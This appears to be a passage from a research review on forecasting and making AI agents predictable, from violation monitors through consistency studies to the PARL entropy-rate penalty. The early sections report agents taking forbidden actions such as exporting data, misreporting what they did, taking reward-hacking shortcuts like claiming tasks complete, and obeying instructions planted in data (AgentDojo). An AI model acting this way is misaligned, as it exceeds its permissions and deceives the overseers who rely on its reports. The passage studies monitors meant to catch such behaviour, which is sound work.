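Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested this with pairs of office-type tasks. The tasks in each pair differ only in one fact, such as a line in a policy, that determines whether the agent may take a critical action like exporting data. The agents were four open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b. After reading the decisive fact, they took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model.

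There were three forecasters. The first, an internal readout, was a weighted sum of the agent's activations. The second, a text classifier, had learned which words in the agent's history are associated with violations. The third was another language model, not trained on examples, that read the agent's history and its chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes before acting).

The scores below are AUROC values, meaning the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violation. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect forecaster gets 1. Fayyazi and colleagues compared only cases with the same model and task template, so a forecaster gained nothing by knowing which tasks tend to produce violations. The chain-of-thought monitor scored about a third of the cases.

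| When the forecast was made, and what the violations were compared with | Internal readout | Text classifier | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent read the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Just before the tool call: the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Just before the tool call: the same action with permission | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Just before the tool call: both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

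The high scores come from forecasts made just before the agent acts. By then the agent has finished reasoning and is about to write the command, so software could hold the action back, but a person would have no time to react unaided. At the earlier moment, the best forecaster ranked only 58% of pairs correctly.

Reading the agent's internal state gave a small advantage at that earlier moment, but the text classifier did better once the agent began writing its plan. Just before the tool call, the internal readout was better at distinguishing violations from the agent's other actions, but worse at distinguishing them from the same action taken with permission, since the permission appears in the text that the other forecasters read. Across both comparisons, the readout was not clearly better than the text classifier and was slightly worse than the chain-of-thought monitor. However, it takes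 under 20 microseconds per action, while a call to the monitor takes 33 seconds.

Before the agent reads the decisive fact, all the forecasters score between 0.48 and 0.51, no better than chance. No forecaster limited to the agent's text and activations could do better, because both versions of the task are identical up to that point, so nothing the agent has written or computed can depend on whether the action will turn out to be allowed. A forecaster might still predict that the agent will export the data, since that action is the same in both versions. This limit does not apply to a supervisor who has already read the policy, because she knows more than the agent does.

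A readout with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At the threshold Fayyazi and colleagues used, the readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of critical actions that the agent had permission to take. If 20 of 1,000 critical actions were unauthorized, a readout that flagged 90% of those and 10% of the rest would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

The readout seems to detect whether the agent believes it lacks permission. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on types of safety rule absent from its training data. But it gave no warning in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. The agents mistook the planted instructions for requests from the user, so they did not believe they lacked permission. The researchers then refitted the readout on 29 AgentDojo tasks, which raised its AUROC there to between 0.92 and 0.98.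 They did not test it on agents trained to hide their intentions from it.

In the same study, researchers tried to forecast whether an agent that had broken a rule would misreport what it had done. Under ordinary instructions, the text classifier scored 0.76, the readout 0.67 and the chain-of-thought monitor 0.65. When the researchers told the agents to keep permissions out of their written reasoning, the readout rose to 0.81 while the monitor stayed at 0.65. The text classifier scored 0.78, too close to the readout's score to show which forecast better.

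### Forecasting the next risky step

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, used information from an agent's current step to predict its next action. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the purpose of its task. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. The models then acted in a text-based household game with added shortcuts, such as choosing a lenient grader or claiming that the task was complete.

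The forecaster combined up to three kinds of information. An activation score measured how much the agent's activations resembled those of a model trained to reward-hack. The entropy of the agent's word choices measured its uncertainty as it reasoned. The context included the step number and the previous action. The main results are for Qwen:

| What the forecaster predicted | Information used | AUROC | Cases caught by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps |
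|---|---|---|---|
| A bad next action (53% of steps) | Activation score | 0.565 | 19.7% |
| | Entropy | 0.601 | 25.7% |
| | All internal signals and context | 0.667 | 30.6% |
| Use of a shortcut (2.5% of steps) | Activation score | 0.769 | 67.9% |
| | Activation score and entropy | 0.744 | 61.4% |
| | All internal signals and context | 0.756 | 60.3% |

For bad actions in general, flagging steps by activation score worked no better than flagging them at random, which would catch 20%. Adding entropy and context helped. For shortcuts, the activation score alone did best on both measures in the table. But Wilhelm and Kao prefer a third measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when fewer of the top-scored steps are false alarms. Adding entropy raised that area for shortcuts from 0.134 to 0.156, compared with 0.025 for random guessing.

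Here too, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Flagging 20% of the 7,322 steps means about 1,464 alarms, and the activation score caught about 125 of the 184 shortcuts.

A high activation score did not reliably predict cheating. The Qwen model trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.97, but took shortcuts in 1.9% of steps. The model trained on an equal mixture averaged 0.89 and took shortcuts in 45% of steps. Because the main test pooled these models, a forecaster could also score well by recognizing which model it was watching, without knowing when that model would take a shortcut.

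Results outside Qwen were weaker or were based on few cases. The Llama models in the main comparison took no shortcuts, and Falcon's data contained only 23. In a simulated online shop, the forecasts of bad purchases by Qwen had an AUROC of 0.596, based on 30 such purchases.

Wilhelm and Kao forecast an action before the agent had started reasoning about it, while the best scores in *The Agent Knew* came after the reasoning was complete. This difference in timing probably explains much of the gap between 0.67 or 0.77 and 0.94, though the tasks and models also differ. It also fits the predictive guardrails study by Zhao and colleagues, in which several forecasters missed many more violations in later actions than in the one the agent had just proposed.

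### Consistency and confidence across model generations

For a forecaster who knows only the task, the rate at which repeated runs agree sets limits on accuracy. If an agent takes action $a$ with probability $p_a$, two runs agree with probability $c=\sum_a p_a^2$. The best possible guess names the most likely action and is right with probability $p_{\max}$. Since $p_{\max}^2 \le c \le p_{\max}$,

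$$c \;\le\; p_{\max} \;\le\; \sqrt{c}.$$

If two runs agree 49% of the time, for example, the best guess is right between 49% and 70% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers compared the attempts at each task by outcome, how often the agent took each type of action, the order of its actions, and its use of resources such as time and money. For example, the runs "search, read, write" and "read, search, write" score 1 on action frequency because they contain the same actions, but only 0.33 on order because turning one into the other takes edits at two of the three positions.

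Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They were much more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order of those actions. A forecaster could therefore predict whether an agent will search the web more reliably than when it will do so. Resource use varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

Over these two years, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in a narrower sense, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence tracks its success. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing the task.

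This kind of predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

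Running an agent several times can give an outsider a better warning of failure than the agent's stated confidence. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had three models answer 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, five times each. Disagreement between runs predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, against 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. This method works only where repeating a task is harmless, as it is when an agent only looks things up. It also misses errors that the agent makes on every run, which were 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors in Mehta's larger test of 200 questions.

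### Whether more capable models vary more

The evidence on model size is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Where they could, they set the models' sampling temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults, which may have made them look less consistent. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable overall than similar models without reasoning.

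In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools used and 0.69 for the inputs to those tools. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

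The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than GPT-4.1 on both tool order (0.92 against 0.91) and inputs (0.81 against 0.69), but the confidence intervals overlap, so these differences may be due to chance. Ambiguous instructions had a clearer effect, with input similarity falling from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on ambiguous ones. The agents' final replies were word-for-word the same less than 5% of the time. If this is the share of pairs of runs that match, the inequality above implies that someone who knew only the task could guess the exact reply at most about 22% of the time.

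Mehta found that the two most accurate models varied least. In ten runs per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took an average of 2.3 and 2.4 different sequences of actions, and answered 82% and 80% of questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro took 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2, with accuracies of 72% and 74%. Four models from four companies are too few to show that greater capability causes the lower variation. Agents also tend to vary more on questions they find hard, and controlling for difficulty weakened the link between consistency and accuracy.

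In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency. They split the error into bias, from repeating the same mistake, and variance, from giving different answers on different attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

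Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and the number of actions they took. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though their accuracy was similar. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore indicate that a model is struggling, but letting it reason longer does not necessarily make it more erratic.

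As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise without the model becoming less predictable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05 has an error-incoherence of 50%, but its answers vary half as much. The measure covers only answers and test results, so it can miss differences in the actions that led to the same result.

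Training can also reduce how much an agent's behaviour varies. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) introduces a measure of how far an agent's behaviour diverges between runs that share the same history. In its experiments, fine-tuning with this measure as a reward significantly reduced variation on several benchmarks and for several model sizes.

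## When predictability costs reward and when it is free

The return a designer must give up for a more predictable agent depends on which policies the task allows. For agents with several objectives, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines one policy as *dominating* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. When the objectives are return and predictability, the policies that no other policy dominates form the frontier.

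### Choosing a point with a penalty weight

A designer can pick a point on the frontier by subtracting a penalty from the return. The agent then maximizes

$$R(\pi) - k\,U(\pi),$$

where $R$ is the return of policy $\pi$, $U$ is the observer's uncertainty about its behaviour, and $k$ is the amount of return the designer would give up to remove one bit. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use this form, with the entropy rate as $U$.

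Suppose a task allows only three policies, and $U$ is the uncertainty about a whole episode:

| Policy | Return | Uncertainty (bits) | Score at $k=0.1$ | Score at $k=0.25$ | Score at $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10.5 | 2 | 10.3 | 10 | 8.5 |
| C | 10.2 | 1.5 | 10.05 | 9.825 | 8.7 |

B earns 0.5 more than A but adds 2 bits, so A beats B when $k$ exceeds 0.25. Neither dominates C, which earns more than A and is more predictable than B. But C is not the best choice at any value of $k$, because it beats A only if $k$ is below 0.133 and beats B only if $k$ is above 0.6.

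On a graph of return against uncertainty, the straight line from A to B reaches a return of 10.375 at 1.5 bits, and C lies below that line. Optimizing a weighted sum of return and uncertainty never selects a frontier policy that lies below a line between two other policies, so it never selects C.

Other rules can find C. The designer could choose the policy with the highest return among those with at most 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Qiu and colleagues favour *Tchebycheff scalarization*, which measures how far each policy falls short of the best available value on each objective and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. It then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best values here are a return of 10.5 and an uncertainty of 0 bits. If a unit of return counts four times as much as a bit, the largest weighted shortfall is 2 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C, so the rule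 picks C.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same problem in Deep-Sea Treasure, a small grid game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The weighted sum missed solutions in the dents even with 11 settings of the weights. The Tchebycheff rule also lost some solutions it had found earlier in training, so a rule that can reach a solution in theory may still miss it in practice.

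### Why a hidden coin flip doesn't help

With ordinary rewards, randomizing between policies can fill in the non-convex parts of the frontier of achievable returns. An agent that flips a coin between two policies at the start of each episode earns the average of their returns on every objective. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that, with discounted rewards, the achievable returns form a convex shape, so some set of weights recovers each point on its frontier. Qiu and colleagues show that this can fail when the agent must be deterministic.

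Uncertainty doesn't average in this way. Suppose the agent plays B with probability $p$ and A otherwise, the observer cannot see the coin, and the two policies never produce the same episode. Then

$$R = 10 + 0.5p, \qquad U = 2p + H(p),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty that the coin itself adds. A fair coin gives a return of 10.25 and 2 bits, so B dominates the mixture. Matching C's return takes $p = 0.4$, which gives 1.77 bits, more than C's 1.5.

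If the agent announces the result of the coin flip, or follows a published timetable instead, $H(p)$ disappears. An agent that announces its choice and plays B three times in four earns 10.375 with an average of 1.5 bits, which beats C. C is therefore on the frontier only if the agent cannot tell the observer which policy it is about to use.

A coin that the agent flips only once does not raise its entropy rate, because the flip adds at most 1 bit in total, and that bit's contribution to the average per step approaches zero over a long run.

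### When predictability is free

The hospital robot may face two equally fast corridors. Always turning left earns the same return as flipping a coin, but it removes the 1 bit of uncertainty that the coin flip would give the nurse at every junction. Any positive $k$ therefore breaks the tie in favour of the predictable policy.

More generally, an agent that sees the full state of its environment never needs to randomize. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the highest return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that mixes its actions can expect at most

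$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;\le\; \max_a Q(s,a),$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) cites the standard result that such an agent has an optimal policy with neither memory nor randomness.

This lets an observer who sees the same state and knows the rule predict the agent's actions, without reducing the agent's reward. It does not remove randomness in the surroundings. If a fire door in one corridor jams at random, the robot may have to take a slower route to make its next position certain.

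Deterministic policies that earn the same reward, such as "always left" and "left on odd days", can also differ in how easily people predict them, so the designer has to choose between them with a particular observer in mind.

### Information the observer lacks

Predictability reduces reward when the best action depends on something the observer cannot see. For example, suppose a bed blocks the left corridor one day in ten, and only the robot's camera shows it. A delivery by the left corridor earns 10 when the corridor is clear and 4 when it is blocked, while a delivery by the right corridor earns 9.

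A robot that follows its camera averages a return of 9.9, and the nurse has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about its turn. A robot that always turns left is fully predictable to her but averages 9.4. Removing the 0.469 bits this way lowers the average return by 0.5, which is worthwhile only if $k$ exceeds about 1.07. Showing her the camera picture, or having the robot signal its turn in advance, would remove the same uncertainty and keep the return at 9.9.

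### Opponents

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the choices match, and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to flip fair coins, which requires one random bit per player per round.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) proves that a player whose choices fall $\varepsilon$ bits short of one bit of entropy per round loses at least $\varepsilon$ points per round to the best opponent. The opponent works out the player's likelier choice in each round and plays against it. If that choice has probability $q$, the opponent gains $2q-1$ points on average, which is at least the missing entropy, $1-H(q)$.

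The player's loss also depends on how it spreads its randomness across rounds. A player who chooses heads 90% of the time uses 0.469 bits of randomness per round and loses an average of 0.8 points. If it flips a fair coin in 46.9% of rounds and chooses heads in the rest, it uses the same amount of randomness but loses only 0.531 points, even if the opponent knows which rounds are which. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) gives a simpler proof of an earlier result that covers all two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The result is that, over many rounds, a player with limited randomness does best by dividing play into blocks and using up to two strategies in fixed parts of each block.

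Only randomness that the opponent cannot see protects the player. Valizadeh and Gohari show that if 30% of the player's random bits leak, the player can guarantee only the payoff it could guarantee with the remaining 70%. This holds whether or not the player knows which bits leaked.

An agent can be unpredictable to an opponent but predictable to its supervisor. For example, a security robot could choose its patrol route with a pseudorandom generator and share the key with its owner. Hubáček and colleagues note that a short key is enough against opponents with limited computing power, if pseudorandom generators exist.

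Being predictable also need not reduce a player's reward when the players' interests are not directly opposed. Hubáček and colleagues describe a game in which one player can make the same move every time and the other gains nothing from knowing it. These theorems do not show how often real opponents exploit predictable AI agents, which is an empirical question.

### Agents without memory

An agent that cannot tell some situations apart may do better by randomizing. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) therefore let their agents learn random policies as well.

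*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with three states and two actions. The agent always sees the same thing, so its policy is just a fixed probability for each action. Action 0 gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2, depending on the state, and action 1 always gives −0.5. The best policy takes action 1 about 39% of the time and gets more reward than always taking the same action. An observer then has about 0.96 bits of uncertainty about each action, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin flip.

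An agent can need such randomness only when its observation is ambiguous. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that an agent can act deterministically without losing reward whenever its observation could have come from only one state.

Agents can also use memory in place of randomness. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a proof that deterministic policies with limited memory can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy for the task. It also cites experiments that cast doubt on how widely random policies outperform deterministic ones among agents without memory. Adding memory makes an agent easier to predict only if the observer can track what the agent remembers.

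### Exploration during training

An agent has to try actions to learn how much reward they bring. Suppose a robot's trip takes 4 minutes through the left corridor and usually 3 through the right, but the first time it goes right, a bed delays it and the trip takes 6. If the robot always goes left after that, almost every later trip takes a minute longer than it needs to.

The randomness in many training methods helps to keep an agent from settling into a poor habit, so a strong penalty on unpredictable actions from the start of training could lock one in. Designers can switch off the randomness after training, so the loss of reward need not continue once the agent is in use. But an agent that goes on learning in the hospital still has to explore.

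### Moving along the frontier or shifting it

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the frontier that a designer reaches by varying $k$ usually lies inside the true one. A better training method shifts this reached frontier outwards, which can raise return and predictability together.

If training were perfect, the agent trained without a penalty ($k=0$) would have the highest return available, and a penalized agent could at best equal it. So when a penalized agent earns more, the unpenalized baseline must have fallen short of the best policy for the return that the experimenters measured.

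An agent trained with a penalty for unpredictability might earn more reward than a baseline trained without it for several reasons. The penalty may steer training away from policies where it would get stuck. It may also help the agent generalize by discouraging it from relying on accidental details of its training situations. Or the experimenters may have trained the baseline badly, with unsuitable settings or too few steps.

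To tell these apart, they should give both agents the same effort in tuning and the same amount of training, repeat the training from several random starting points, and test both agents in familiar and new situations:

| Why the penalized agent earned more | Familiar situations, after equal tuning | New situations, after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained baseline | Lead disappears | Lead disappears |
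| Better optimization | Lead remains | Lead usually remains |
| Better generalization | Little or no lead | Lead remains |

Another useful check is to continue training the agent without the penalty. If the agent keeps its higher return, the baseline could have reached that return too, but its training failed to find a policy that does. Comparing both with a third agent under an ordinary restraint, such as a smaller network, would show whether the gain comes from penalizing unpredictability in particular. The same checks apply to methods that reward simple behaviour.

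Whether predictability costs reward also depends on how reward is measured. In a simulated highway task, Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a version that had a predictability penalty of $k=0.1$. With the penalty, average total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.1, and the entropy rate fell, meaning the agents became more predictable. But the penalized agents also drove more slowly and stopped overtaking, and their episodes averaged 28.6 steps instead of 24.4. Dividing average reward by average episode length shows that reward per step fell from about 0.77 to 0.74. PPO also trains on discounted reward, which gives less weight to the extra steps at the end of a long episode, so it may have done well on its own objective despite the lower total.

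### Whether agency itself reduces predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, make a more general claim, that any system gives up some predictability once it can choose its actions. Their measure, *bi-predictability*, is

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')},$$

where $S$ is the state, $A$ the action and $S'$ the next state. The numerator is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the state and action reduces uncertainty about the next state.

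Hafez and colleagues say that a system has agency if it meets three conditions:

- The state does not fully determine the action, so $H(A\mid S)>0$.
- The action affects the next state, so $I(A;S'\mid S)>0$.
- Predicting forwards and backwards leaves different amounts of uncertainty, so $H(S'\mid S,A)\neq H(S,A\mid S')$.

They prove that $P$ is at most 1/2. The numerator cannot exceed either $H(S')$ or $H(S)+H(A)$, and the smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum. They argue only intuitively that agency lowers $P$ further, because actions add internal freedom that the system must keep coupled to its surroundings.

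Their definition rules out a $P$ of exactly 1/2, because reaching it requires perfect prediction in both directions, which breaks the third condition. But a system can meet all three conditions and get arbitrarily close to 1/2, so the definition implies no minimum loss.

Choice by itself does not lower $P$ either. Suppose $S$ and $A$ are independent fair coin flips and $S'$ records both. The action is a free choice and affects the next state, yet $P = 2/(1+1+2) = 1/2$. An observer who sees $S$ still cannot guess the action better than chance.

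The robot that turns left on odd days and right on even days is the opposite case. If the state is whether the day is odd or even, then $S$, $A$ and $S'$ each have 1 bit of entropy. An observer who sees the state can predict every action and every next state, but $P$ is only 1/3. In general, if the state has the same entropy $h$ before and after the action, $P$ cannot exceed $h/(2h+H(A))$. Any variation in the actions lowers this upper bound, even when the state fully determines them.

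So $P$ does not measure how well an outsider can forecast an agent's actions. The first condition does imply that an observer who sees only $S$ must have some uncertainty about them, but that is true by definition. Under the same condition, an agent that always takes its single best action in each state, as IMPALA did in the Sokoban experiments, would not count as having agency. And since $P$ does not include reward, the claim has no bearing on how much return an agent loses by being predictable.

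Hafez and colleagues measured a $P$ of about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for trained agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. These systems differ in much more than agency, and the researchers also calculated $P$ differently for each. They divided each variable into 16 ranges for the pendulum and 3 for the robot, and included $H(A)$ only for the robot. They could isolate the effect of choice by comparing $P$ for the same trained robot when it samples actions at random from its policy and when it always takes the average action.

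## Penalising random trajectories: the entropy-rate method

Because ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies only by their expected return, any predictability in a trained agent is a by-product of the task.

### Methods that reward randomness

Some popular training methods favour unpredictable actions. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a *maximum-entropy* method, which means that it adds a bonus for random actions so that the agent keeps exploring. In each state $x$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

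$$\sum_u \pi(u\mid x)\,Q(x,u) \;-\; \alpha\sum_u \pi(u\mid x)\log \pi(u\mid x),$$

where $u$ is an action, $Q(x,u)$ is the value of taking it, including later bonuses, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With natural logarithms, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$.

Suppose turning left is worth 10 to the robot, turning right is worth 9, and $\alpha$ is 1. Without the bonus, the best policy is to turn left every time. With the bonus, the robot turns left 73% of the time, which leaves the nurse with 0.84 bits of uncertainty about each turn and lowers the average value of the robot's turns by 0.27.

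### Turning the entropy rate into a cost per step

Jarne Ornia and colleagues reverse the incentive with their method, Predictability-Aware RL (PARL). It maximises the discounted return minus $k\,\bar h^{\pi}$, where $k$ is the penalty weight and $\bar h^{\pi}$ is the entropy rate of the states the agent passes through.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward or cost at each step, whereas the entropy rate describes a whole trajectory. To get a cost per step, Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An observer who knows the policy and the current state then learns nothing more from the earlier history. Let $P(x,u,y)$ be the probability that action $u$ in state $x$ leads to state $y$. The observer's forecast averages over the actions the agent might take:

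$$P_\pi(x,y)=\sum_u \pi(u\mid x)\,P(x,u,y).$$

The entropy of this forecast is the *local entropy*,

$$l^{\pi}(x) = -\sum_y P_\pi(x,y)\log P_\pi(x,y),$$

and its long-run average is the entropy rate.

Standard algorithms also require the penalty for an action to stay the same when the policy changes, but local entropy depends on the policy. At a junction of two dry corridors, the robot always goes where it steers. The penalty for a left turn there is 0.469 bits if the robot turns left 90% of the time, 1 bit if it turns left half the time, and zero if it always turns left.

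PARL therefore uses a substitute, the *surrogate entropy*:

$$s(x,u) = -\sum_y P(x,u,y)\log P(x,u,y).$$

This is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the observer knows the action. It depends on the surroundings and the action, but not on how often the agent takes that action.

For example, suppose one corridor has a wet floor. Each step there takes the robot where it intended 80% of the time and slides it sideways 20% of the time, which adds 0.722 bits of entropy per step. A step in a dry corridor adds none. If the wet corridor earns 1 unit of reward per step and the dry one earns 0.9, the robot scores higher in the dry corridor when the penalty of $0.722k$ per step exceeds the 0.1 difference in reward, so when $k$ is above about 0.14.

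### How the surrogate relates to the true entropy rate

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the average surrogate cost in a state is never higher than the local entropy. The difference between them is the mutual information between the action and the next state:

$$l^{\pi}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}[s(x,u)] = I(U;Y\mid x) \ge 0.$$

If the policy is deterministic, an observer who knows the policy also knows the action, so the difference is zero and the surrogate equals the true entropy rate.

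Their main theorem follows from this. The surrogate is an ordinary cost, so some deterministic policy $\hat\pi$ has the lowest average surrogate cost. Writing $\bar h_s$ for that average, for every other policy $\pi$,

$$\bar h^{\hat\pi} = \bar h_s^{\hat\pi} \le \bar h_s^{\pi} \le \bar h^{\pi}.$$

So $\hat\pi$ also has the lowest true entropy rate. A designer who only wants to minimize the entropy rate can minimize the surrogate instead, as long as the final policy is deterministic.

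The theorem does not include reward, but the same reasoning works if the return is also an average per step, because $R - ks$ is then an ordinary reward, and some deterministic policy maximizes its average. PARL's main objective, however, combines a discounted return with a long-run average. For this combination, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training reaches a local maximum of the objective with the surrogate in place of the true entropy rate. The policy at that maximum could still act at random.

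### The surrogate's blind spot

An agent can be highly unpredictable and have no surrogate cost at all. Here are four policies for a robot choosing between corridors, with costs in bits for the first step:

| Policy | Local entropy | Surrogate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same dry corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Always the wet corridor | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Coin flip between two dry corridors | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flip between a wet and a dry corridor | 1.361 | 0.361 |

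The nurse can't guess which dry corridor the robot will enter, but each action has only one possible result, so the surrogate cost is 0. In a fully deterministic environment, every action has a surrogate cost of 0, so even a robot that acts completely at random reaches the minimum, and the penalty does nothing to make it less random.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to deterministic minimizing policies. The designer can also switch off the coin flips after training. Even then, the nurse has to learn which corridor the robot takes, whereas the entropy rate measures uncertainty for an observer who already knows.

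Penalizing actions instead of states does not necessarily solve the problem. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) penalizes the entropy of the agent's action sequence, estimated with a model that predicts each action from the situations before and after it. If the later situation shows which corridor the robot ended up in, the model can infer which way the robot turned, so the coin flip would again incur almost no penalty.

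### The training loop

The agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities, so PARL learns a model of them along with the policy. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and the software stores what happened.
2. The dynamics model trains on the stored data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. The software computes the surrogate cost of each step and averages these costs to estimate the entropy rate.
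4. It works out which change to the policy would raise the return and which would raise the entropy cost, then moves the policy along the first minus $k$ times the second.
5. It updates two value functions, one for future reward and one for future entropy cost.

The value function for entropy matters because an action that costs nothing now can lead the robot onto a wet floor later.

If the return is also an average per step, a simpler version needs only one value function. It adds $k\log P(x,u,y)$ to the reward, which penalizes less probable outcomes more heavily. On the wet floor with $k=1$, the penalty is 2.32 for a slide and 0.32 for a normal step, for an average of 0.722.

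Errors in the model cause errors in the penalty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a bound on these errors for environments with a finite number of states. With 1,000 states, if the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the surrogate cost can be wrong by up to 0.18 bits per step.

For robots with continuous positions and speeds, they assumed that the next state follows a bell curve around the model's prediction. The surrogate is then the logarithm of the squared prediction error plus a constant. They trained on the squared error instead, because the logarithm became extremely negative when the prediction was almost exactly right.

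This change can reverse which policy looks better. Suppose one policy has squared errors of 1 and 1 on two steps, and another has 0.01 and 3. The first has the lower average squared error, but the second has the lower average logarithm of the squared error. Training on the squared error puts more weight on avoiding large errors and less on further reducing small ones.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that the penalty does little to discourage exploration in practice, because the model is inaccurate early on and its noisy estimates encourage exploration. They also train the model on random behaviour first, and their software can delay the penalty until the agent has learned for a while.

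### Experiments on grids and roads

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested PARL in two small grid worlds where the agent could avoid randomness. In the first, it had to get past moving obstacles to reach a goal worth 1 point. It could switch the obstacles off, but then it earned only 0.95. The PARL agents consistently switched them off, giving up 5% of the reward for a successful run.

In the second, part of the floor was slippery, and an agent on it had a 35% chance of spinning to face a random direction. A longer path around it was safe. Agents trained with plain PPO crossed the slippery floor, while PARL agents consistently took the longer path.

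These tasks suit the surrogate well because the randomness comes from the surroundings. The driving tasks suit it less well because the agent shares the road with other simulated cars. On the highway, where the penalty made agents drive more slowly, raising $k$ from 0.1 to 1 changed little. Average total reward fell from 21.1 to 20.9, and the entropy rate fell from −1.43 to −1.51. The entropy rate can be negative because these tasks have continuous states, so only the differences matter. Under the formula above, a fall of 0.69 roughly halves the squared prediction error.

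At a roundabout, the penalty had the opposite effect on speed. DQN is another standard training algorithm:

| Agent | Average total reward | Average episode length (steps) | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 22.5 | 26.9 | 3.09 | −0.55 |
| PPO | 29.3 | 32.9 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| PARL, $k=0.1$ | 28.9 | 33.0 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| PARL, $k=0.5$ | 18.0 | 23.5 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
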